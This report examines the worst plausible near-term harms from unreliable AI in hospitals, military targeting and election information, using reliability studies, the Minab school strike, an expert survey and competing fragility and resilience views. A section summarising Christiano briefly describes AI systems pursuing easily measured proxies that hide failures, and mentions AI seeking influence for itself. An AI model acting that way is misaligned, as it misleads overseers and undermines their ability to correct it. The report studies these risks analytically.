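# The worst plausible near-term harms from unreliable AI in medicine, war and political campaigns

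## What counts as unreliable AI, and how an error becomes a harm

Doctors, armed forces, government offices and election campaigns now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information and recommend what to do with it. These systems are often useful, but they sometimes make mistakes. A program that reads scans misses a tumour, and the patient goes home untreated. A targeting platform lists a school as a barracks, and an officer approves the strike. A chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, and she discovers the error at the polling station. The technologies differ, but in each case a machine produces a wrong output, a person relies on it, and someone who may never have used the system is harmed.

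### Terms

An AI system is unreliable if it works often enough for people to rely on it but fails at a rate, or in cases, that its users cannot predict. A system that fails all the time does little damage for long, because people stop using it. Users can also correct for errors they can predict, so a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is harmless to anyone who knows about the error.

A very capable system can therefore be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. They drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches success) and safety (a limit on how bad failures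 get). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two test sets, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose over that period, but reliability improved only a little.

The study's finding on predictability matters most for deciding when to rely on a model. Recent models are better calibrated, so answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. On the general assistant tasks, though, the confidence scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models they became worse. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets four in five right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user decide which answers to check. The study used only two test sets, and neither involves a patient or a target, so it supports the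 distinction between capability and reliability better than it supports any figure for a hospital or a headquarters.

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or summarises while a person formally decides. Armed forces use such software to filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and propose actions, including whom or what to attack (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). Renato Wolf, writing on how armies verify targets, defines these systems as ones that may propose a person as a target but leave the final decision to an operator.

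Software counts as decision support if an operator formally makes the decision, whether after studying the evidence for an hour or by clicking "approve" within seconds. In some systems, a setting determines whether the software supports the decision or makes it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own.

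In this report, "near-term" means roughly the five years from the end of 2026 and covers systems now in use and their direct successors. The "worst plausible harm" is the most severe outcome that follows from documented error rates and present uses. It may depend on one unprecedented event, but not on one at every step. For example, a hospital alarm that misses hundreds of patients qualifies if the miss rate comes from records and hospitals already use the alarm.

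The UK government uses a similar rule in emergency planning. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it bases its planning on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It estimates the likelihood of non-malicious risks over five years and of malicious risks over two, because malicious threats can change much faster.

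That difference in time frame is one reason to distinguish error from deliberate misuse. A party operative who sets up a chatbot to send the other side's supporters a false deadline commits fraud, while a chatbot that gives the wrong date when its makers wanted it to give the right one makes an error, although the voter loses her vote in both cases. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also distinguishes accidents from misuse, and both from misalignment, in which the system works as designed but the design did not match what people wanted.

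The distinction is somewhat less clear in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, lists unreliability, unpredictability and human over-reliance as risks of decision-support systems, and warns separately that opponents may tamper with data to deceive AI systems. An army that acts on data its enemy has doctored has been deceived, and has also made the mistake of relying on that data. This report covers only the mistaken reliance.

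### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of unreliability is a false output, where the software produces an untrue statement or label. In one of several incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a chatbot run by New York City's government gave businesses illegal advice.

A correct process can also produce an error when its data is out of date. When American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026, US intelligence databases still listed it as a military facility, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. A better model does not by itself fix this kind of error. Somebody has to correct the record or build a check that flags old records.

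AI systems can also fail on cases unlike those in their training data. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, supplied a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs in training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it learned partly from doctors' own diagnoses. On a ward, a warning is most useful before a doctor has written that prescription, when the tool doesn't have this clue.

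A silent failure is an error that nobody notices. Suppose a program condenses forty intelligence reports into one page for an officer and drops the report that mentions families living next door. Every sentence on the page is true, so the officer has no reason to question it. Blanchard and Bruun warn of AI faults that users can hardly perceive, some of which come to light only after serious harm. An error can be silent whatever its cause, including a stale record or an unfamiliar patient. If a sepsis alarm misses a case, for example, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient.

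### From output to correction

An error passes through five steps: output, review, action, harm and correction. In the case of the missed tumour, the output is the program marking the scan as clear. A radiologist then looks at the scan and agrees. She is the reviewer, the person who is supposed to check an AI output before anyone acts on it. The hospital acts by sending the patient home, and the harm follows as the tumour grows. The correction comes months later, when an audit finds a run of similar misses and the hospital switches the program off or fixes it.

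The chain can break at several points. The radiologist may see the tumour, or the patient's own doctor may order another test for an unrelated reason. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar point about military AI when they compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

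The protection that human review gives depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers catch before they cause harm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, lowers that rate. Some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes, to identify old intelligence by itself, according to officials cited in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, though optimistic about AI on the whole, acknowledges that a person who must approve every output can end up approving them without scrutiny. A reviewer who checks an output against the same outdated record that produced it will also miss the error, because the two will agree.

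The time between an AI system's output and the resulting harm determines whether anyone can step in. A family told by letter that a benefits office is stopping its payment may have some weeks to object, whereas a missile in flight leaves minutes at most. Engineers call a process tightly coupled when its steps follow so quickly or directly that there is little time to stop an error. The time to correction runs from an error's first harm until someone stops or fixes the system. Correction comes too late for the first victim but can protect others. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline and she learns the true one a day late, she has lost her vote, but her complaint may keep the chatbot from misleading the next thousand people who ask.

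### A rough estimate of harm

The steps translate into a simple product:

harms = decisions × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × share of uncaught errors that injure

In a hypothetical example, a system contributes to 1,000,000 decisions and gives a wrong output in 2% of them, or 20,000. Reviewers catch 80% of these errors and miss 4,000. One in ten of the missed errors injures someone, so the system causes 400 injuries. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors and everything else stayed the same, they would miss 12,000, and injuries would rise to 1,200.

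Halving the detection rate has tripled the damage, because the share of errors that gets through has risen from 20% to 60%. By the same arithmetic, a more accurate system can do more harm. Suppose the developer cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, and reviewers, reassured, now catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Harms then rise from 400 to 600. Experiments can test whether reviewers do relax in this way, and by how much.

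The number of decisions depends on how long the system runs before someone corrects it. If the million decisions in the invented example came at 10,000 a day, the system ran for 100 days and caused four harms a day. The total would have been 40 if someone had stopped it after ten days, and 1,460 if it had run for a year. A small error rate is therefore not reassuring by itself in an office that takes years to hear complaints.

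The formula needs care, partly because its terms are not independent. Reviewers presumably catch absurd errors more easily than believable ones, and the believable ones may be more dangerous. For a silent failure such as the missing intelligence report, the detection rate may be close to zero even if the system's average is high.

It also leaves out three things. The first is whether errors are shared, because it gives only an average. The same average could describe 400 harms spread across a hundred hospitals over a year, or 400 on one morning when every hospital has installed the same faulty update and the emergency wards are full. The second pattern is called correlated failure, in which many users suffer the same error at once because they rely on the same or similar systems or data.

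Harms vary enormously in severity, but the formula counts a late refund and a death as one harm each. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, a standard method in risk analysis. They still keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average. Those rare, severe cases are the ones that matter when assessing the worst plausible harm.

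Harm from lost trust is even harder to count. After a well-publicised failure, patients may refuse a screening program that would have helped them, and voters may disbelieve a correct notice from the election office. The error harms these people even though they never received a wrong output.

### Where the three views part

Three views of the danger differ in their estimates of these quantities. The first is that AI errors make societies fragile, because many institutions rely on the same few systems, reviewers stop checking, and each failure weakens the bodies that would have to deal with the next. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein asked readers to weigh cascading consequences along with probability and severity. He expected many parts of society to break at once, though more from the over-efficient pursuit of proxy goals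 than from plain error. The second view is that societies absorb AI errors much as they absorbed those of earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, and that audits, liability and regulation prevent much of the remaining harm, but it leaves military AI out of its analysis. The third view is that human error is the larger danger, since without AI a fallible person would usually do the same work. Former military officials took this view of the Minab strike, telling the news site Semafor that people and stale human-curated data were to blame, not AI, as Military Times reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The three views disagree about whether reviewers catch enough errors, whether errors occur separately or together, how severe the uncaught ones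 are in each field, how fast institutions notice and learn, and how many people would have come to harm without AI.

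## The view that AI errors make societies fragile

The idea behind this view is older than modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. He came to the subject through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979.

### Normal accidents

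Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line, the parts interact in a simple sequence. If one machine jams, the next runs out of work, and everybody can see why. In a nuclear plant, one component often serves several others, and two small faults can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can see directly. Perrow called these interactions complex. People can manage them if they have time to think. A university has many complex interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a clash in the exam timetable. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, the operators don't understand what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

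At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The control room indicator showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it was shut. Another reading suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Perrow argued that every safeguard added to prevent failures is also a new part, which can itself fail or interact with the others. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

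Human review of AI can go wrong in a similar way. When a radiologist signs off a scan that a program has marked as clear, the patient's own doctor has less reason to order another test. If the radiologist barely looked at the scan, her signature adds little scrutiny and makes another test less likely.

Perrow also thought such systems were hard to manage because tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise. He doubted that one organisation could do both. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews, disagree.

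His theory doesn't imply that every use of AI is dangerous. A benefits office that sends letters and hears appeals is loosely coupled, whereas an air-defence battery in automatic mode is much closer to a reactor. But AI can make a loosely coupled institution more tightly coupled, as when the benefits office lets a program stop payments on the day it flags a case.

### AI that relies on AI

*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar worry to AI. It argues that people rarely give up a useful thing, so they come to rely on it, as Ireland relied on the potato until blight destroyed the crop. AI systems then come to rely on one another. In the essay's example, a chatbot queries a search engine and gets a page whose writer had used another chatbot to summarise a report on a Covid model. The model's programmers had used an AI coding assistant. Such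 chains fail all the time, but they work well enough for people to build on them, so the dependence grows. The essay argues that once diagnosis, military protection, news and the electricity supply all rest on interdependent models, societies should demand more reliability than any past technology has achieved.

A long chain of steps is reliable only if each step is extremely reliable. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time. Raising each step to 99.99% brings the chain to 99.8%. Engineers count such figures in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. According to one reply to the essay, even two nines are extremely hard to reach for anything involving AI, and a system with three would soon become less reliable without constant work, because conditions change.

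The replies also include a counterexample. Human drivers crash roughly once in 100,000 miles and pass several hazards on each mile, so they avoid a crash at about 99.9999% of hazards. Self-driving cars have reached similar reliability, which shows that enough work can make an AI system very reliable at one well-defined job.

Because the essay is about the survival of humanity, it treats a perfect record as necessary but not sufficient. That standard is too strict for most ordinary uses. Search engines constantly return poor results and do little damage, because the user can look at the next one. How reliable a system must be depends on whether anybody can catch its errors and what happens if nobody does. The essay's point about dependence is stronger, because an error rate that a hospital could tolerate while its doctors can still read scans unaided may become dangerous once they no longer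 can.

### Mediocre but trusted systems

People can come to depend on AI that isn't very good. A program that is worse than a specialist can still replace her if it is cheaper and the buyer can't tell the difference. Suppose a company that owns clinics dismisses most of its radiologists and buys a program that writes fluent, confident reports but misses more tumours. The company saves money at once, but the harm to patients appears years later, and few of them will ever trace a late diagnosis to the program. The remaining radiologists spend their days correcting its worst reports, while fewer students train for a job that seems to be disappearing. By the time somebody proves that the program is worse, the company may no longer be able to hire enough radiologists to replace it.

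*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) argues that because accidents already happen without AI, AI makes things worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaces. This could happen if AI makes more mistakes than people but costs less, especially if somebody other than the owner pays for the accidents. It could also happen if AI makes fewer mistakes but runs large interconnected systems, where one failure brings down the rest.

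The clinic story is also plausible only if insurers, courts and competitors miss the problem for years. That is more believable for a missed tumour than for a collapsed bridge, since the patient might have had a late diagnosis anyway. The story is therefore strongest for harms that are hard to attribute and don't involve a public failure.

### When the measurements improve and the world does not

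In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower kind of failure. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If she wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, she can't learn how by trial and error, because she can't quickly measure whether she has succeeded. Machine learning makes people far better at reaching easily measured goals, so Christiano expects institutions to improve faster at reducing reported crime, for example, than at preventing crime.

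In his account, improving the measurement gradually stops serving the real goal. For example, a police force that sets out to reduce complaints ends up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while people notice such problems, choose better measurements and ban the worst abuses. But the system becomes too complicated for people to understand unaided, so they automate the corrections too, and the automated systems again pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer.

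A system of this kind does what its owners asked, so its behaviour isn't an error in the ordinary sense. But institutions use the same measurements to find errors. Suppose a benefits office tunes its software to reduce complaints. The software might make fewer wrong decisions, or it might make the complaints form so tedious that most applicants give up. Managers see complaints fall either way, but in the second case the wrong decisions continue and take longer to correct while the office appears to be improving.

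Christiano gives no dates, and the later stages of his story require AI that can outreason people across much of society. The early stage, in which people still recognise bad measurements and replace them, is more relevant to the next five years.

The second part of his post is mainly about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is a different problem from error. But it also describes a cascade of failures that could begin without that motive. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes automated systems into conditions unlike their training data. Some fail, which makes conditions even more unfamiliar for the rest, and frightened people make mistakes too.

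### The polycrisis argument

Bales, who works at the University of Oxford, tries to show how separate harms could add up to a catastrophe. He divides the argument into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as accidents, cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- These harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have caused alone.
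- The total will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

He uses "catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is far worse than any harm that errors could plausibly cause over five years. His starting assumptions are more modest: no single country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit.

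Bales's argument depends mostly on the claim that harms interact. He proposes a general mechanism for this, in which one harm weakens society's capacity to respond to others. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest that weakens governments. Dealing with one harm also uses up money, staff and attention. Covid occupied so much of the UK's government, medical and scientific capacity that at its peaks the health system had little to spare. Wealthy people can buy protection, for instance by using a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one, so those with the most power to fix a problem may feel it least. False information makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

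Applied to errors alone, the argument might go like this. During a severe winter, a triage program used by several hospitals starts sending seriously ill patients to the back of the queue. Chatbots give the public wrong advice about where to go instead. The government's few AI specialists are already busy with thousands of wrongly stopped benefit payments, so the hospitals wait two weeks for help. Each failure lasts longer than it would have alone.

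Errors play a fairly small part in Bales's account. He gives accidents two paragraphs, and most of the other harms he describes come from deliberate misuse or from changes in the economy. Without the harms from misuse and economic change, fewer remain to interact. He also claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study.

### What 272 experts expected

A recent survey of specialists in AI risk seems to support the pessimists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three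 rounds of questions from September to November 2025.

The researchers divided AI risks into 24 categories, and each expert rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. If governments and organisations carried on as before, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. With "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions, the average stayed above 10% in five categories and above 5% in all 24.

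The category closest to unreliable AI is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. The study's text doesn't give a separate estimate of its chance of catastrophe, but with precautions the estimate lies between 5% and 10%, because the category isn't among the five that stayed above 10%. "False or misleading information" is also about error, since the study defines it as false content that AI produces or spreads inadvertently. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked only twentieth in severity, although it was the eighth most common choice when experts named their three greatest concerns.

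These numbers call for caution because the definition of catastrophe covers events as different as a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, and the first is much easier to imagine. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind. At least one participant asked whether to count all the harm that AI does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it, a choice that could greatly change an estimate.

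The participants were also specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Some had volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but within that margin a stated 10% could be 1%. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that the team wasn't saying these things would definitely happen (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

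The survey's biggest gap for the polycrisis argument is that it didn't estimate the chance of several catastrophes happening together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding up the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The survey shows that many specialists take Bales's first claim seriously, but it doesn't measure his second.

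### Do harms reinforce each other or prompt correction?

The second claim is the weakest step in the view. Bales concedes in a footnote that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. He sets this possibility aside because he is describing how things could go badly. That is reasonable in a study of possible dangers, but it leaves open which effect is larger.

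A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose errors in hospitals and errors in benefits offices would each cause 100 harms a year on their own, and every harm in one field adds *k* harms in the other. Each field then suffers:

harms = 100 ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.2, each field suffers 125 harms, and if *k* is 0.5, each suffers 200. As *k* approaches 1, the total grows without limit. This is the case of the feedback loops that worry Bales most, which weaken slowly or not at all with each round. *k* can also be negative, if a scandal in one field makes the other more careful. If *k* is −0.2, each field suffers 83 harms. Bales doesn't estimate *k*, and even its sign is uncertain.

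For *k* to be positive, the two fields must share something that can run short. Medical regulators, military lawyers and election officials are mostly different people with different budgets, so a bad year for one needn't leave the others understaffed. Reinforcement is more likely where fields rely on the same few technical specialists, the same courts or the same public trust. If a chatbot misleads a voter about a deadline, she may also ignore a correct warning from her hospital. But shared resources can also help correct errors, since a specialist who finds a fault in a hospital's model can warn the benefits office that uses the same one.

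The best defense of the fragility view comes from *What failure looks like*. Precautions are expensive, so governments may not take them until they get a clear warning. Christiano argues that if institutions are good at fixing small failures, they may never get the warning of a medium-sized one, and the first large failure may then come when dependence on AI is greatest. This could be true, but it makes the view hard to test, because quick correction, normally evidence of resilience, becomes a reason for worry. If a disaster confirms the view and a decade without one doesn't weaken it, the number of disasters can't show whether the view is right.

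The view would be much weaker if a serious error in one field regularly led other fields to tighten their checks, and similar errors then became rarer in those fields. It would also be weaker if the rest of government kept its usual response times while one department dealt with an AI failure. Christiano's concern would look weaker if outside auditors rechecked a random sample of scans or benefit decisions and found error rates falling as fast as the institutions report.

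Dependence is the easiest part to test directly. A hospital can switch off its diagnostic software for a day, with extra staff on hand, and compare the doctors' accuracy and speed with their performance before the hospital adopted it. If they do much worse, the hospital has become too fragile to cope with the program's failure, even if the program has never made a serious mistake.

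## The view that societies absorb AI errors

People who expect societies to absorb AI errors argue first that hospitals come to depend on a program gradually, which gives them a chance to find its faults. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for this view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect people to adopt AI over decades and to control it through the kinds of rules and habits that made earlier technologies safer.

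### Why adoption is slow where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but a hospital must still test the product, train its staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulator before using it. A better model does little to speed up these steps, and each delay gives people another chance to catch a fault.

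Electricity spread in this way. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from it, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers.

The essay's more direct evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests. But the list shows only that institutions are slow to adopt new methods. The applications have spread widely, and a simple formula can also wrong many people. Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis tool, which the essay cites as a reason for caution, when its failures became known.

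Self-driving cars are a better example. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, because a lost game hurts nobody. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of trial and improvement, but it took them more than two decades, because they could expand each round of road testing only a little beyond the last. Careless companies also did worse in the market. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety results and took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

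A car crash is easy to see and trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently: researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, competition pushed companies to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. The clinic that replaces its radiologists with a worse program is closer to social media, because the harm is hard to trace.

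### Control outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect developers to build a model that never makes mistakes, and they doubt that a person can usefully approve every output. They rely more on the methods engineers use to keep other fallible machines safe. These include auditing the system before its release and at intervals afterwards, using software to alert a person when its behavior changes, limiting its access to the data and tools its task requires, and ensuring that staff can undo what it does.

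A benefits office could combine several of these safeguards. Its program could flag a payment as suspicious but not stop it. A clerk could restore any stopped payment the same day, and the program could shut down automatically if it flagged twice as many people as usual in a week. The program would be no more accurate than before, but fewer of its uncaught errors would harm anyone, and a sudden fault would affect fewer decisions.

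In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

Somebody still has to make organisations pay for precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies in the garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries neglected safety while others suffered the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. This history supports their view, but it also shows that a resilient society may learn only after a disaster. New York overhauled its factory safety laws after a fire at the Triangle garment factory killed 146 people in 1911, and the new laws made later workers safer.

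### Resilience rather than restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls to contain it. Limits would also leave fewer suppliers, so more people would depend on each model and be exposed to its flaws, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread among machines running Microsoft Windows. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory reports of failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government, all of which would help however AI develops.

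Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against restriction is mostly about misuse. To prevent errors, a government would more likely restrict particular uses of AI than the models themselves, for instance by keeping an unproven program out of emergency wards. They don't oppose such restrictions in general, and they credit medical device regulation with some of the caution they observe. But they warn against labelling a whole field "high-risk" when it includes tasks as harmless as turning scanned forms into text.

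*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) qualifies their case. They write that nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, and that they should have presented resilience more clearly as an answer to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They also accept that the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast, which they had attributed to a cognitive bias, has a real basis, because new capabilities reach users at once, whereas early internet users had years of slow, expensive connections in which to learn.

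Narayanan and Kapoor have become more pessimistic about governments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In May 2026, he and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they didn't expect a smooth transition by default, and called policy on resilience so far "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many other bodies to act together, which they think the US government does poorly. They also point out that slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, who needn't wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Slow adoption protects better against error, which does harm only where somebody has started to rely on the system.

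In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement).

### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe resilience more systematically. They borrow climate policy's distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Adapting to AI means reducing the harm from capabilities already in circulation. In their scheme, a use of AI leads to an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact. A society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the consequences.

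Their election example is about deliberate manipulation. Somebody uses AI to make fake political media, voters are misled, perhaps about when or where to vote, and the result no longer reflects what the electorate wanted. To avoid this, governments can make election interference a crime, and social media platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a human. As a defence, public campaigns can teach people to judge what they see, and platforms can label synthetic content. As a remedy, officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election.

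The same steps apply to honest mistakes. If a chatbot might give voters the wrong registration deadline, its maker can have it refer all such questions to the election office. The office can also post the right date to every household, so that misinformed voters might notice the error. If people miss the deadline anyway, a court may be able to extend it. But remedies can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues list Germany among the countries that have rerun votes. In the September 2021 federal election, some Berlin polling stations ran short of ballots and kept voters waiting for hours, and the city did not repeat part of the vote until February 2024.

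Societies adapt in a cycle of three steps. They identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, which starts the cycle again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, and they don't assume it happens by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and societies took decades to act on smoking after most people understood the harm. AI's role in a harm is often harder to trace than a cigarette's, so even the first step may take years, and a society that needs ten years for one cycle won't complete it in the near term.

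### Organisations that keep failures rare

Some organisations learn much faster. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. By Perrow's reasoning, both should have had far more serious accidents than they did. On a carrier, jets take off and land about a minute apart on a crowded deck, close to fuel and bombs, and many of the crew are young and soon move on. The researchers called organisations like these "high-reliability organisations".

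The Berkeley group found that these organisations combine central control with freedom to improvise by switching between the two. Perrow had doubted that this combination was possible. In quiet periods, a carrier's crew follows rank and written procedure. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about the problem, sometimes a junior sailor, makes the decisions, and for certain emergencies everybody follows a rehearsed drill.

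Researchers in this field often describe an incident on the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. A seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they honoured the seaman at a ceremony. He could report his own mistake without fear of blame, and the navy had spare capacity because the planes could land elsewhere. Anyone on the deck, however junior, may also halt flight operations without asking a superior. Air traffic control has spare capacity too. When one controller's airspace gets crowded, a colleague can help, a supervisor can divide the area between two people, and managers can hold planes on the ground.

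A hospital could copy these arrangements. A radiologist who missed a tumour because she trusted the program would report the mistake without being punished, any doctor could suspend the program, and enough staff would remain to read the scans without it. Those staff are expensive, and a hospital that bought the program to save money on radiologists will be tempted to cut the extra staff who make it safe to use.

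The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a different doubt in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal. He found a long run of close calls, including several during the Cuban missile crisis, and organisations that had often played down their mistakes rather than learned from them. The case had seemed to favour the Berkeley group because no weapon had exploded by accident. Another difficulty is that a carrier's crew knows about a crash at once, while a hospital may not learn of a missed tumour for years. The carrier is therefore a better model for uses of AI in which errors show quickly and the institution will pay for idle capacity.

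### Is adoption still slow?

Building such organisations takes time, so the view depends heavily on slow adoption, which looks doubtful given the figures for 2026. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 22% of firms were using AI at the end of July, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Armed forces have also adopted AI quickly, and US Central Command was already using the Maven Smart System at the time of the Minab strike.

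Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that people can have access to AI without relying on it for consequential decisions. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use a system, for how long and for what. A study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. A firm among the Census Bureau's 22% may likewise use AI only to draft advertisements.

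This is a good reply, but those figures are about two years old, and light use can do a lot of harm when it is so widespread. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users asks a question on which their health or their vote depends, and 2% of them receive a wrong answer and act on it, that is 24,000 people a week. No hospital or election office has had a chance to check the answers they received.

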